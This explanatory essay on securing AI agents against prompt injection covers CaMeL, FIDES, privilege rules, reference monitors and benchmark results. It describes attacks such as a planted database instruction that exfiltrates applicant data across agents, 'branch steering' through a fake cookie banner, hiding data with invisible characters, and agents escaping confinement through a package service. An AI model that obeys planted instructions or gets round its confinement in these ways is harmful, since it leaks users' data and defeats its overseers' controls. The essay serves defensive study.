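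Counting properties is an imprecise way to measure risk. The original support agent and the reworked one both have all three properties, but the original can expose 10,000 records and the reworked agent can expose only one.

### Only the privileges of whoever wrote the text

An online conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval, produced a finer-grained rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let an outsider use its privileged tools, so it shouldn't let a model use them while reading that outsider's email.

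In the earlier notation, the rule puts C inside S, so the attacker's reach doesn't grow. The rule also correctly distinguishes the two versions of the support agent. A customer may see her own record, so an agent reading her ticket may open that record but no one else's.

Read strictly, however, the rule would forbid the lamp refund, because the customer can't issue refunds herself. The shop could allow it by giving every customer the right to a refund of up to $200 on a recent order, on her word alone. The agent would then be using a right that the customer has. The shop was already doing something close to this, but it would now have to decide openly how much it is willing to pay on an unverified claim.

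The rule causes even more problems for a personal assistant. If a dentist's office emails a patient to confirm an appointment, an assistant that has read the email couldn't add the appointment to the patient's calendar, because the office itself can't write to that calendar.

Applying the rule also requires keeping track of whose messages have influenced the agent. An agent that has read messages from two people should keep only the privileges they both have. The restriction has to last as long as either message, or any note based on it, remains in the model's input. An agent that reads many people's messages in a day would soon be able to do almost nothing. A system can avoid this by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

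### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that has tools but never reads outside text and another that reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how the parts fit together. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe.

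1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no calendar entries. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads today's calendar, has the text tidied up and emails the result to John Doe.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the calendar entries in a variable, and the planning model never sees what the variable contains.
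3. To tidy up the text, the interpreter passes the entries to a second, quarantined model. An injected instruction may fool this model, but the model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. It carries these tags over to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies, which are short pieces of code. A policy might refuse to send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

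A malicious calendar entry can't add a tool call, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the entry. CaMeL therefore removes most of premise 4, that text can change which permitted action the agent chooses. The entry can still change the wording of the email to John Doe, and the policies in the last step exist to limit this sort of influence. (The designers call their tags "capabilities", but a tag describes a value and doesn't grant a right to use anything, as Hardy's tokens do.)

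*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Several agents shared each task, and the researchers ran 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when every agent used it.

Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without CaMeL. Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks didn't adapt to their targets, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. The main reason to trust CaMeL is its design, which keeps an injection away from the planning model whether or not any model detects it.

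CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the data policies, so these drops came from the separation alone. A company that also enforced policies would have to write them, and its agents would probably fail some additional tasks.

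### How an instruction crosses between agents

Every attack that still succeeded in those tests exploited a gap between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the gap with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent notifications. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague called Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

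The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator put its summary into the message it wrote to the notification agent, which treated that message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the message, including the planted instruction, and wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and to the outsider.

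The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the gap if even one tool returns untrusted text. Their repair divides each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change, which reduced usefulness by only another 3.2 points on average. The problem resembles the one Hardy raised about file names, since in both cases the receiver needs to know who supplied each part of a request.

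### Labels in products

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft that gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may see it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, and when the planner needs to know something about them, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If untrusted text reaches the planner, the system refuses consequential actions from then on.

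With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated tasks. Without them, practical attacks succeeded, so the labels protect an agent only when policies enforce them. FIDES also completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1, because hiding text in variables kept more actions available.

Information-flow control has since moved into products. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework. According to the announcement, most agents rely on a defensive system prompt or a home-made list of permitted actions, and neither is deterministic. However, such a list is deterministic if ordinary code enforces it. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding agent and for MCP.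 In one of its scenarios, a stranger files a problem report that instructs a coding agent to copy private code into a public comment. Labels let the system detect that the comment's text came from a private source and refuse to publish it.

Labels tend to spread. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that every value may end up with every label, and the labels would then no longer distinguish anything. Designers then have to allow exceptions, as Rajani and colleagues did, and each exception depends on somebody's judgement.

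### Tasks that change along the way

A planner that hasn't read anything must be able to guess what the task will involve. In AgentDojo this is usually easy, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require it, each with a harmless instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. These are their results with GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a model:

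| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Marking outside text as data | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Choosing the tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which adjusts the agent's permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 9.0% |

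CaMeL's perfect security is worthless here because the agent completed no tasks. The test used only the kind of task CaMeL handles worst, and most real workloads would include simpler ones. But Progent, which was built to adjust during a task, also did badly. Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until the agent was almost useless.

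Writing the policies is a further obstacle. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested other defences on the same tasks but left CaMeL out because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

A planner can sometimes cope by preparing for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, but CaMeL doesn't allow its planner to do this. The planner instead wrote a long program with a prepared response to each thing that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. An average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. That is impressive for an agent whose planner never sees the screen, but few customers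 would accept such a large drop in performance.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Most of these designs fit the general position of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026), which argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate program, the "reference monitor", should check every action against an explicit policy that nothing the agent reads can extend.

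Unlike resistance to injection, the monitor stops a forbidden action whether it comes from an attacker, an honest mistake or a misaligned model. People can also read and check a policy. If they make it stricter, everything it already forbade stays forbidden, whereas a retrained model may lose some of its old resistance.

Proponents of this approach acknowledge that the policy is hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent gets its job in conversation, and the job may change halfway through. When a user asks an assistant to "sort out my trip", neither can predict which accounts the task will require, because a problem such as a full hotel may change the plan. Even a simple rule against sharing sensitive data depends on what counts as sensitive, which no formal language can settle.

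If a model translates the user's wishes into a policy, security again depends on a model, so the researchers want translators whose output someone can verify. They concede that any automatic test of whether a formal rule matches an ordinary sentence will be uncertain, so it is unclear how reliably that output can be verified.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by describing six designs for agents with narrower jobs, because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. CaMeL is an example of one of these designs. In the strictest design, the model only matches a request to an item on a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. In another, a separate model reads each document and can answer only yes or no. If the question is whether a file is an invoice, the worst outcome is that a malicious file is mistaken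 for one.

This would suit the shop quite well, because most tickets ask for one of a few things. A model could read each ticket and assign it to one of five categories, and ordinary code could do the rest, but a customer with an unusual problem would get a useless answer or have to wait for an employee. So the difficulty of writing policies in advance is a strong objection to a secure general assistant, but a much weaker one to a secure support agent.

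Another objection is that a capable model will find a way around whatever confines it, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the confinement was incomplete, because the package service would make requests for the agents that they were forbidden to make themselves. This is true, but a defender can say the same after any escape, and it doesn't help a company find the gap beforehand. Where permissions are tight, attackers who want to do more than the agent can do once more need privilege escalation to obtain further permissions first.

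### The case for better models

Training models to resist injections has the great practical advantage of taking no tools away. In Li and colleagues' tests, Meta SecAlign completed as many tasks as an unprotected GPT-4o with a quarter as many successful attacks, and they judged such training the most practical of the defences they tried. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the training, because the model Meta started from already had an attack success rate of only 11.9%. That model also completed just 10% of its tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it wasn't capable of carrying them out.

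The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed rules alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and that developers can add classifiers and other imperfect safeguards. Its members sell agents and have an interest in keeping them useful, but AgentDyn supports the argument. For a user who wants one assistant for everything, a model that resists 99% of attacks may be better than a secure one that can't complete the user's tasks.

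The bound on expected loss is p × L(C), and halving either factor halves it, so a company should want both better models and tighter permissions. But p is an estimate from past attacks, and Gray Swan's stronger attacker showed that it can jump from under 1% to over 90% when somebody finds the right approach. A refund cap limits the loss whatever attackers discover about the model. That is a decisive reason for a company that can't bear the worst loss to start with permissions. After that, better models are the main protection against misuse of the permissions the agent has to keep.

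### Harm through an action the task needs

Permission rules can't prevent the harmful use of an action that the task requires. An assistant that answers email must be able to write emails, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that an injection could still alter what a permitted message says. For example, it might make the assistant hide private details in the reply using invisible characters.

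Even if nobody can alter an agent's plan, an attacker may still determine which of its steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already contained a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They also tried having other software and a second model check what the agent saw, and designed attacks to defeat each kind of check.

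Suppose the shop adopts all of these defenses. The agent can reach only the ticket's own customer, the payment system allows 20 refunds an hour, and a planner that never reads tickets has written a program that refunds an item if it arrived broken. A quarantined model reads each ticket and outputs yes or no for whether the item was broken. A customer buys a $200 lamp, receives it in perfect condition, and writes that it arrived in pieces. The model outputs yes, and the shop pays him $200. To prevent this, the shop would have to check the lamp's condition, perhaps by asking for it back before paying.
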